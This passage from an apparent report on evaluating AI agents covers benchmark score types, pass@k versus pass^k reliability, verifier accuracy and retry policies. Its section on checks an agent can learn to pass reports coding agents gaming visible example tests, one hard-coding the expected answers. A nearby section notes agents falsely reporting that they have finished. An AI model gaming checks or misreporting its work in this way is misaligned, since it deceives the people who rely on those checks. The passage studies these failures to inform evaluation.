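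Scores are also sometimes published without a label. OpenAI's launch table lists 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but doesn't define the percentage. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports a partial score of 59.3% for Astra and a full pass rate of 34.2%. A reader who assumed that OpenAI's figure was the share of jobs completed would have overestimated that share by about 25 points.

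### Tests of paid and everyday work

OSWorld 2.0 still tests how well an agent operates a computer. Other benchmarks take their tasks from work that people pay for or hand to an assistant. These benchmarks differ in who judges the result and how good it has to be.

| Test | Work | Who judges | Standard for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Human experts | At least as good as a professional's work | 2.5% in October 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 |
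| Epoch AI's real-work test | Tasks from Epoch AI's own work | Epoch AI, by hand | What it expects of an employee | No model met it on any task |
| ShellBench | Everyday requests to assistants | Mostly an AI model | Every criterion met | 62.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Projects that professionals had completed | Mostly scripts | Full credit against an expert's reference | 24.0% in June 2026, 47.5% by December on revised tasks |

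The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring whether a client would accept the work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it as about 250 projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each requiring hours or days of work. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even the best agent therefore fell short of the professional on most projects. But a client might accept slightly worse work at a much lower price, so these rates could understate how often an agent is worth using.

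Epoch AI applied a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. It is hard to write checkpoints for these faults, and a test graded by scripts could miss them. The result applies most directly to research organisations, and a firm with more routine work might have found the same agents acceptable.

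To test agents on ordinary requests, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built *ShellBench*. They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by subject and had developers build 100 tasks from the common patterns. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, some outdated or in conflict with each other. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion, and more than half of the criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of an email. Averaged over five scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. The team also used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, and used its runs and those of Opus 5.5 to check whether tasks were fair and difficult enough. Both choices could have affected the order of the models, though it is hard to say in which direction.

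One ShellBench task illustrates how harsh all-or-nothing grading can be. The agent has to choose a restaurant that a whole group can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support its choice. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed, and 518 failed only because the answer didn't name the required files. Those 518 answers would have satisfied most people who wanted a dinner reservation, but not an auditor. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, defends the strict rule on the grounds that a single missing requirement can decide whether work such as a payment reconciliation is usable. The rule is right for payments, but because it also fails answers that many users would accept, a buyer needs to read the criteria before deciding what a 62.5% pass rate is worth.

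For Agents' Last Exam, professionals submitted past projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned these into tasks that software can mostly check. The first results from Sun and colleagues repeat the pattern of OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 82% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench but passed 23.3% of the exam's comparable tasks and 24.0% of the whole exam. About three quarters of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures the team examined came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly lacked knowledge of the field, which a test of clicking and typing would not reveal.

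### How far the short tests misled

A score of 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified was about four times too high as a forecast of success on hour-long office jobs. This was not a fault in the older test, which measured whether agents could carry out small operations on a computer, something they had largely learned to do. Yuan and colleagues found that agents usually failed on OSWorld 2.0 because they lost track of requirements, missed new information or guessed when they should have asked, and rarely because they struggled with basic screen control or coding. Short tasks mostly don't test for these failures, because the request contains nearly everything the agent needs.

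Scores on long jobs have risen quickly, so it would also have been wrong to conclude in June 2026 that these jobs would stay out of reach. Binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 doubled within about three months, though repairs to the test may explain some of the increase. On the Remote Labor Index, the best result rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. In the first results for Agents' Last Exam, no agent passed more than 2.6% of the hardest group of tasks. In Snorkel AI's later results on the same version, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 15.8% of that group and 38.2% of all tasks.

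Changes to the tasks also make this record harder to interpret. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 tasks, Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, up from 38.2% and 34.2% on the previous version. Part of the rise to the current best of 47.5% therefore comes from the change of tasks. But on the earlier version alone, the best pass rate is 12 points above the 26.6% listed for GPT-5.5, so most of the progress since June looks real.

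So a poor result on long tasks goes out of date quickly, which is a reason to repeat a trial every few months. But an agent's expected score next year does not justify deploying it today.

### Rankings and rates

Benchmark scores might show which agent is better even if they poorly predict each agent's success rate. Comparing the two generations of OSWorld provides a rough check. The OSWorld-Verified scores below for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 come from R&D World.

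| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, binary completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, but the drop from short tasks to long ones varies by model. Fable 5's rate on the long tasks is 42% of its rate on the short ones, while Sonnet 4.6's is only 12%. Models with similar scores near the top of the older test can also differ widely on long jobs. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 1.5 points on the older test and by about 15 points on long jobs. Some of the larger gap comes from the revised tasks that Fable 5 took, but Anthropic's earlier partial scores for the two models were also ten points apart.

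Four models from two companies are not much evidence, and the models' ranking is less consistent across different kinds of work. On the first version of Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 passed 27.0% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 26.6% and Fable 5 passed 25.7%, though Snorkel AI warns that its results may understate Fable 5's performance. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 score almost the same on ShellBench, but Fable 5.2's success rate on freelance projects is about twice GPT-6 Astra's. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

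The scaffold can also change which of two models scores higher. In the ShellBench results, Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 64.7% to 60.0% in OpenAI's Codex but loses by 55.4% to 63.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Across the models tested in every scaffold, the model mattered far more than the scaffold, with a median spread of 47.9 points between models and 8.3 between scaffolds. Among the five best models, the spreads were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between scaffolds. A large lead on a benchmark is therefore good evidence that one agent is better than another at similar work, but a small lead is not, particularly if the buyer will use a different scaffold.

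Absolute rates depend even more on the type of work. Sun and colleagues found that two leading models' average partial scores ranged from below 25% in education to roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment. Public tests also cover fields of work unevenly. The same team counted 55 fields of computer-based work and found that OSWorld includes tasks from 5 of them, the Remote Labor Index includes tasks from 14, and 16 major benchmarks together leave out 13. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) likewise found that agent benchmarks are not concentrated in the areas that account for most human work and economic value.

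An organisation can use public rankings to choose two or three candidate agents, but it has to measure the success rate on its own work. The most direct way is to take jobs its staff have already finished, give each agent the same files and instructions the staff had, run it in the organisation's own scaffold, and count how many results the organisation would have accepted without changes. For expense claims, that means claims the finance department would have paid as submitted. This gives a binary completion rate for the organisation's own jobs and standard, which published scores don't provide.

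## Success on one attempt, at least once, and every time

An organisation that runs each of its jobs once learns the agent's average success rate, but not whether the agent would complete the same jobs again. Two runs of one task can end differently because models choose their words and actions partly at random, and web pages can take longer to load on one run than another. Researchers measure this variation by running every task several times. They can then count the results in three ways, which may give very different percentages for the same agent.

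### Three measures from the same runs

First-attempt success, written pass@1, is the chance that one run of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. At-least-once success, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds. Every-time success, or pass^k, is the chance that all k runs succeed. All three are equal when k is 1. As k grows, at-least-once success never falls and every-time success never rises.

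To estimate them, testers run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. They then average these quantities over all tasks:

pass@1: c / n

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding every time in three runs is 56 / 120, or 46.7%. Only two runs failed, so any three runs include a success, and the estimated chance of succeeding at least once is 100%.

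With few runs, raising the observed success rate to the power k instead of counting gives too high a figure on average. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task and a tester runs the task three times. The true chance of three successes is 12.5%, but this shortcut gives 25% on average. The matching shortcut for at-least-once success, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives too low a figure on average.

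Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced the estimator for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), refining a measure that Kulal and colleagues had used in 2019. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's early coding model Codex on 164 short programming problems and checked each attempt with unit tests, which run a program and check its output. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt and 77.5% at least once in 100 attempts.

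A programmer with good tests can throw away 99 bad attempts, but a customer service agent usually has one chance with each customer. For that kind of work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts. GPT-4o, the best model tested, averaged 61.2% on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

### Two agents that both score 80%

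Suppose two agents take a test of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on any given attempt.

| Runs of each task (k) | Agent A, at least once | Agent A, every time | Agent B, at least once | Agent B, every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
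| 8 | 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |

It takes two runs of the test to tell the two agents apart. Agent A gets the same result both times on every task, while Agent B gets different results on about 32 of the 100 tasks.

Evaluators have to compare the results task by task, because the overall score may barely change between runs. On a benchmark the size of OSWorld, Agent B would fail a different fifth of the tasks each time, but its lucky and unlucky results would largely cancel out, so its score would have a standard deviation of only about two points.

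Real agents fall between these extremes, and their average success rate limits how far they can go in either direction. Let p_i be an agent's chance of success on task i, and p the average of p_i over all tasks. If runs of a task are independent, the chance that all k runs succeed is p_i^k.

This can't be larger than p_i, because multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by itself never makes it bigger. Every-time success therefore can't exceed p, and it equals p for an agent like A, which always succeeds or always fails on a given task. The lower limit comes from the shape of the curve x^k, which bends upwards. For such a curve, the average of the p_i^k values is at least as large as p^k (a case of Jensen's inequality), and the two are equal when every task has the same chance of success, as with Agent B. So

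p^k ≤ pass^k ≤ p

Applying the same argument to the chances of failure gives

p ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on 86% of tasks on average in a single attempt, the share it completes every time in eight attempts can be anywhere from 30% to 86%, and the share it completes at least once can be anywhere from 86% to almost 100%. Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified comes from a single run, so it is consistent with any point in those ranges.

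The range of possible every-time success rates narrows as the average approaches 100%. At p = 0.99, the rate over eight runs is between 92% and 99%, so the exact figure matters little to a buyer. For GPT-4o's 61.2% average on the retail tasks, the range is 2% to 61%. The measured rate was just under 25%, which means the agent's failures were partly confined to particular tasks, but it was also inconsistent on many others.

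### Repeated runs of computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld tasks, with the same request and starting desktop each time. Over ten runs, Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

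The official leaderboard lists an average of 62.6% for ten runs of this agent. If the runs in the study had a similar average, the agent succeeded about 63% of the time on the inconsistent tasks. A user who tried one of those tasks once and saw it work would have had little reason to expect later failures.

The researchers also ran six agents three times each. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the measured results. The first of these is p^3, the lowest possible every-time success rate, where p is the first-attempt success rate. The final column divides every-time success by first-attempt success, which gives the chance that an agent that has succeeded at a task once will succeed on the next two runs.

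| Agent | First-attempt success | All three runs succeed | Lowest possible value | Next two succeed after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% | 87% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B in Agent S3 | 32.9% | 22.2% | 3.6% | 67% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 1.6% | 60% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 1.2% | 55% |

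All six agents scored well above the lowest possible value, so they resembled Agent A more than Agent B. The stronger agents were also more consistent. After one success, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an 87% chance of succeeding twice more, compared with 55% for OpenCUA. Today's best agents may well be even more consistent.

### Fixed sampling, fixed plans and a different desktop

One possible cause of inconsistency is the randomness in how a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). To test this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set three of the smaller models to always choose the most likely token. They also used software that prevents other requests on the same server from affecting a model's output. Each model should then have produced the same output whenever it received the same input.

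With fixed sampling, success on all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. No model became fully consistent. UI-TARS still averaged 29.0% on a single run, 8.5 points above its success on all three. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer. If a window opens slightly later, the agent receives a different screenshot and may take a different action.

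Even if fixed sampling had made UI-TARS perfectly consistent, the agent would have solved only the same 29% of tasks every time.

The researchers then fixed the plan as well as the sampling. Before the first run of a task, the model wrote a numbered list of steps based on the request and the opening screenshot, and it received the same list in every run. Compared with ordinary random sampling, success on all three runs rose by 6.3 points for OpenCUA and 1.7 points for UI-TARS, but barely changed for Qwen. A model that plans before trying the task can easily choose a poor plan, which it then follows in every run.

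Plans based on experience worked better for some models. In a further test with more clearly worded requests, a model compared successful and failed runs of a task, then wrote advice and a plan for later runs. After two rounds, success on all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and ended at 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude often worked by writing code, making changes that the planning model could not see on the screen. They also told the planning model which runs had succeeded, so an organisation copying the method would need a dependable way to judge its own runs.

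For the last of these tests, they kept the sampling the same and changed the look of the desktop. One version had a larger cursor, different icons, the dock (the bar of program icons) at the bottom of the screen, and the clock set to Tokyo time. The other had a new wallpaper, a smaller cursor, another set of icons, the dock on the right, and the clock set to London time. The team described all the changes as cosmetic, though a different time zone could conceivably affect tasks that involve dates. They compared three runs on the normal desktop with three runs split between the normal desktop and the two altered ones.

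| Agent | Average, same desktop | Average, mixed desktops | All three succeed, same desktop | All three succeed, mixed desktops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's average fell by only 2.7 points, but the share of tasks it completed on all three runs fell by 5.5 points, a net loss of 20 tasks. That drop was statistically significant, but GPT-5's smaller drop was not. Kimi was already so inconsistent on an unchanged desktop that changing the desktop made almost no difference. In an office where staff arrange their screens differently, an agent like Claude is therefore likely to be somewhat less consistent than repeated runs from one snapshot suggest.

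None of these changes made an agent fully consistent. The same study found that clearer requests and retries with specific feedback also increased every-time success, which suggests that uncertainty about what the user wanted caused some of the inconsistency.

### Customer service agents since τ-bench

The original customer service tasks are now much easier for the best models. Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, reports in *τ-knowledge* that leading models routinely exceed 80% at the first attempt on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a harder test, τ-Banking. Its 97 tasks include replacing lost cards and disputing transactions. The agent has to find the bank's rules in a collection of 698 documents, and a task requires 18.6 of those documents on average.

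The table below adds a later result from Sierra to the March 2026 results. As before, the last column is every-time success divided by first-attempt success.

| Model and access to documents | First-attempt success | All four runs succeed | Next three succeed after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, command-line search | 25.5% | 9.3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, search by meaning | 24.7% | 13.4% | 54% |
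| Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents | 39.7% | 26.8% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, choice of search methods | 37.4% | 20.6% | 55% |

The two GPT-5.2 rows show how the choice of measure can change which system looks better. Command-line search had a slightly higher average, but search by meaning succeeded every time on more tasks. That second gap is only about four tasks, so it could be chance. But Sierra saw the same pattern between models, where some with lower overall scores were much more consistent across repeated trials.

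The Claude row shows that luck in searching explains only part of the inconsistency. Even when given the necessary documents, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 39.7% of tasks on one run and only 26.8% on all four runs. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, first-attempt success rose by about half and every-time success more than doubled, though the newer model also had more ways to search.

More recent results often omit every-time success. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* publishes a single average score for each model, the highest being 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max. With that average, success on all four runs could be anywhere from 7% to 51%. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest test in the family, has AI developers build a customer service agent, which then serves simulated customers. It also scores these agents by their average success, which was 23.9% for the best developer's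 agent and 82.2% for a reference agent built by experts. By contrast, *T1-Bench* (2026) reports both at-least-once and every-time success over three runs.

The best recent evidence on the older kinds of task comes from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), which adapted τ-bench for Japanese and ran each task three times. Claude Fable 5 averaged 84.5% on retail and 99.4% on telecom. *J-tau* reports averages and standard deviations, but not the share of tasks the agent completed in all three runs. That share must lie between 60% and 84.5% on retail and between 98.2% and 99.4% on telecom, so the telecom average alone is enough to show that the agent was consistent on those tasks.

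Yano and colleagues also found two faults in τ-bench that affect repeated runs. When an agent returned an empty reply or a badly formed command, the software treated this as a technical error, tried again, and left the run out of the score if the error persisted. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under this rule but 28.7% when the team counted such runs as failures. The change made little difference to the strongest models' scores. A buyer should ask how a vendor counted runs that crashed or stopped early, because leaving them out can make an unreliable agent look consistent.

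The other fault was that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid after earlier repairs. Vague requests lower every-time success more than the other two measures. If a request doesn't say which of two payment cards to use and the agent picks at random, it passes half of its single runs but passes all four runs in a set only about 6% of the time.

Random grading errors can also make an agent look inconsistent. If an agent always does the work correctly but the grader rejects 5% of its results at random, the agent scores 95% on first-attempt success but only 66% on every-time success over eight runs. If the grader instead always rejects the results for the same 5% of tasks, both scores are 95%. Before attributing inconsistent results to the agent, a tester should check that the task has a clear right answer and that the grader gives the same verdict on the same result.

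### Which measure fits the work

The first-attempt success rate is the share of varied tasks an agent can be expected to complete. If an organisation receives 10,000 different requests that resemble the test tasks, Agent A and Agent B will each complete about 8,000. Staff will have about 2,000 left to do with either agent, even though one is more consistent than the other.

Every-time success is more useful when an agent has to repeat the same job. An agent that prepares a payroll file every month has to get it right twelve times a year, so the relevant figure is its chance of succeeding on all twelve runs. In their survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) also consider every-time success the better measure of consistency for mission-critical uses.

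At-least-once success is a suitable measure for tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. The check must be dependable, and failed attempts must do no harm. Codex's score depended heavily on the check. It solved 77.5% of the problems when unit tests were used to pick the right answer from 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for a single attempt. Agent S3's best-of-ten score of 69.9% on OSWorld-Verified is likewise well below the roughly 78% of tasks it could solve at least once, because its method of choosing between attempts sometimes missed a correct one.

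A vendor can also tune an agent for one measure at the expense of another. Chen and colleagues tested a Codex model at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model varies its output. The best temperature was 0.2 for success on a single attempt and 0.8 for success at least once in 100 attempts. A buyer should check that the vendor measured first-attempt or every-time success with the settings customers will use.

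### Is every-time success too strict?

One objection to pass^k is that real users rarely repeat an identical task, so it seems harsh to give an agent no credit for a task it completed seven times out of eight.

The objection is right about expected yield, which depends only on the average. It is weaker against τ-bench, where the customer's goal and the company's records stay the same across runs, but an AI model plays the customer and words the conversation differently each time. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at the least random setting, so much of the variation came from the customer. Every-time success in that test is closer to the chance that eight customers with the same problem all get the right answer. The objection applies more directly to OSWorld, where every run starts with the same words and the same screen. Even there, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse when the desktop varied, so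 exact repetition had made it look more consistent than it would be in a real office.

Replacing the repeats with different tasks would not make the standard easier to meet either. If eight customers bring eight different problems, chosen at random, the chance that the agent solves all of them is p^8, which is 17% for both Agent A and Agent B because each averages 80%. Since p^k is the lowest value pass^k can take, every-time success is never a stricter standard than serving k different customers without a mistake.

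A better criticism is that the result depends heavily on k. An agent with a 99% chance of success on a task has a 92% chance of succeeding eight times in a row but only a 37% chance of succeeding a hundred times. With a large enough k, any imperfect agent will score close to zero. The value of k should be the number of consecutive successes the work requires, as with the twelve payroll files. An organisation that can tolerate one failure in twelve doesn't need every-time success.

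Pass^k also mixes ability with consistency. An agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent but scores zero, which is one reason Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes separately. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also points out that τ-bench's repeated runs do not test how an agent copes with altered conditions or failing tools.

For an organisation's own trial, the number of successes on each job is more useful than any of the three percentages. Staff can keep doing the jobs that the agent always fails and investigate those with mixed results, where an unclear request or a faulty grader may be the cause. The jobs that it always completes are candidates for automation, but a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. An agent with only a 37% chance of success on a job would still complete it three times out of three about 5% of the time. Eight successes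 out of eight are stronger evidence, since an agent would need a success rate of about 69% to have the same 5% chance of completing all eight.

Repeated runs can be expensive on long jobs. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0, so eight runs of all 108 tasks would cost about $62,000. An organisation with a smaller budget could run every job once or twice, then repeat only the jobs it most wants to automate.

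## What retries are worth in practice

On OSWorld, Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 63% of tasks on a single run and about 78% at least once in ten runs. The second figure relies on the benchmark's grader, which has the answer, to pick out the successful runs. A user who lets the agent try again can't count on that success rate, because something else has to detect failed attempts and will sometimes be wrong. Even when a failure is detected, the attempt may already have sent an email or made a payment.

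### Retrying until a check passes

A verifier is whatever decides, in real use, whether to accept an attempt. It can be a script, an AI model or a person. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct results at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

accepted and correct: pa

accepted and wrong: (1 − p)b

rejected: 1 − pa − (1 − p)b

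After a rejection the agent tries again, and the same probabilities apply. Every round therefore adds correct and wrong results in the same ratio, so the share of accepted results that are correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

however many retries the system allows. With p = 0.7, a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, this is 0.665 / 0.725, or 91.7%. At-least-once success for the same agent is 97.3% after three attempts and approaches 100% with more. Retrying is still worthwhile, because an organisation that acted on every first attempt would get 30% wrong results. But 8.3% of the accepted results are silent failures, and further attempts can't remove them.

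If some tasks are harder than others, extra retries make the accepted results worse. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of success on each task in the easier half and a 45% chance on each task in the harder half, which still averages 70%. The verifier rejects about 9% of first attempts on the easy tasks and 46% on the hard ones, so 84% of the tasks that get a second attempt are hard.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Never accepted | Correct share of results accepted on the last attempt |
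|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 6.0% | 27.5% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 8.6% | 11.1% | 84.2% |
| 3 | 85.3% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 80.6% |
| No limit | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0% | falls towards 79.5% |

The best number of attempts to allow depends on how much harm a mistake does. Second attempts produce about 5.3 correct results for every wrong one that the verifier accepts, and third attempts produce about 4.2. If an accepted error does five times as much harm as a correct result does good, the organisation should allow two attempts and then pass the task to a person.

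Retries also help some agents far more than others. The two agents from the previous section both score 80% without retries. Agent B has the same chance of success on every task, and with this verifier and unlimited retries, 95% of its results would be correct. Agent A always fails the same 20 tasks out of 100. On those tasks, the retries end only when the verifier accepts a wrong result, so Agent A's score stays at 80%.

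*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same effects in code. It used the short programming problems on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex, with at least 200 solutions per problem from each model. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted solutions were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the original tests. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

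For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the original tests accepted about a quarter of wrong solutions. The model had an 87% chance of success on easy problems, which made up 58% of the set, and a 13% chance on the rest. Applying the formula to those figures shows that unlimited retries would raise the model's share of correct answers from 56% to about 72%. The other 28% would be wrong answers that had passed the tests.

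Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm of accepting a wrong solution against the benefit of a correct one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with free computing. At ten times the benefit, almost every model they studied did best by not attempting the problem. These are old models, and some of them gained from many more attempts when mistakes did little harm. The ceiling comes from the verifier, so newer models have one too, although a stronger model's will be higher.

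### How good verifiers are

The rates in the worked example are assumptions, but researchers have measured real ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, tested three verifiers on OSWorld runs. The first was an AI model that judged the record of a run in one pass, and the second was a checking script that an AI model wrote for each task. The third, VeriCUA, is an agent that explores the machine after the run, lists what the request requires, and checks each requirement through screenshots, files or databases. For example, a document can look right on the screen without having been saved, and reading the file shows whether it was.

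*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares three AI judges with human labels on 106 web runs. The paper's own Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it is given the run, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also checks separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

The last two columns below apply the measured rates to an agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts.

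| Verifier | Tasks | Correct results accepted (a) | Wrong results accepted (b) | Accepted results that are correct | Rejected attempts that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-look AI judge | OSWorld | 75.0% | 27.9% | 86% | 45% |
| AI-written script | OSWorld | 78.1% | 25.9% | 88% | 41% |
| VeriCUA | OSWorld | 71.3% | 13.9% | 92% | 44% |
| WebVoyager judge | Web | 88% | 60% | 77% | 41% |
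| WebJudge | Web | 88% | 40% | 84% | 32% |
| Universal Verifier | Web | 69% | 8% | 95% | 44% |

The better verifiers are better mostly because they accept fewer wrong results, and they still reject about 30% of correct ones. With either VeriCUA or the Universal Verifier, 44% of rejected attempts had actually succeeded. Retrying a successful attempt only wastes a run on a benchmark, but in an office it can repeat a job that was already done.

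These rates are rough guides. Sun and colleagues checked VeriCUA against OSWorld's own scripts, which fail some correct results, so VeriCUA may have been right in part of the 13.9%. But a stronger agent's mistakes may look more plausible and be harder to catch. The rates also depend on the underlying model. With a newer model, the WebVoyager judge accepted 28% of wrong web results, down from 60%.

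VeriCUA can also leave a run undecided. It reached a verdict on 78% of the OSWorld runs, and 88.7% of those verdicts were correct. The table counts the undecided runs as rejections, but an organisation could send them to a person instead of running the agent again.

The easiest verifier to use is the agent's own report that it has finished, but it is a poor one because no retry starts when the agent wrongly reports success. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of these false reports and accepted the rest.

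### A check that the agent can learn to pass

The formula assumes that b stays the same across attempts. But b can rise if the agent sees the result of each check and adjusts its work, because some adjustments satisfy the check without improving the work.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case. The researchers asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or analysing a database. Each coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases. It could submit a version, see its score on the examples, and revise. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six unseen cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out.

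In 11 of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the last version scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so a high score on the examples did not indicate a better product. A verifier like this accepts good and bad work at the same rate. When those two rates, a and b, are equal, the formula reduces to p, and the check adds nothing however often the agent retries.

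The code of one of the 11 products contained the answers to its two example cases. In separate tasks that required the coding agents to improve a working agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks of one benchmark and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

The unseen cases were harder by design, so some drop was inevitable, but what they tested was stated in the written requirement. In a follow-up on two of the building tasks, providing two examples instead of none raised the average score on unseen cases by about 30 points, while four examples did no better than two. An organisation that gives an agent test cases to work against should therefore hold back other cases and use those to decide whether to accept the result.

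### Choosing among several runs

Instead of retrying after a rejection, a system can run the agent several times from the same starting point and pick one result. Agent S3 reached its best-of-ten score of 69.9% on OSWorld this way. The judge picked a run without access to the answer, so the score is a fairer estimate of what a user would get than the at-least-once success rate is. The judge's choices achieved about half of the possible gain.

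*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose among ten attempts at a task. For each action, an AI model compares the screenshots from before and after and writes down what changed. It might record, for instance, that clicking Save had no effect, although the agent carried on as if it had. A second model then compares the summaries of the ten attempts and chooses one.

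The method of judging made a large difference. GPT-5 Mini scored 49.8% on a single run. With ten runs and this judge it scored 60.2%, but when an adapted WebJudge rated each run separately and took the highest rating, it scored only 50.4%. Even with the better judge, ten runs of GPT-5 Mini scored lower than one run of GPT-5, which scored 62.6%.

A single run took about 35 model calls and 15 minutes. Ten runs need about 350 calls and two and a half hours of machine time, not counting the judging, though running them in parallel can make the wait much shorter. The judge has to choose one of the ten even when all of them are wrong. Unless a verifier checks the chosen run, the user receives a wrong result without warning on about 30% of tasks.

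### Retrying with and without an explanation

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested retries in their study of reliability. When an OSWorld run failed, they sent the agent a short message saying that the attempt had failed and that it should try again, up to five times. In a second version, an AI model playing the user added two to four sentences about what was wrong. In a third, the agent made only one attempt but started from a clearer request.

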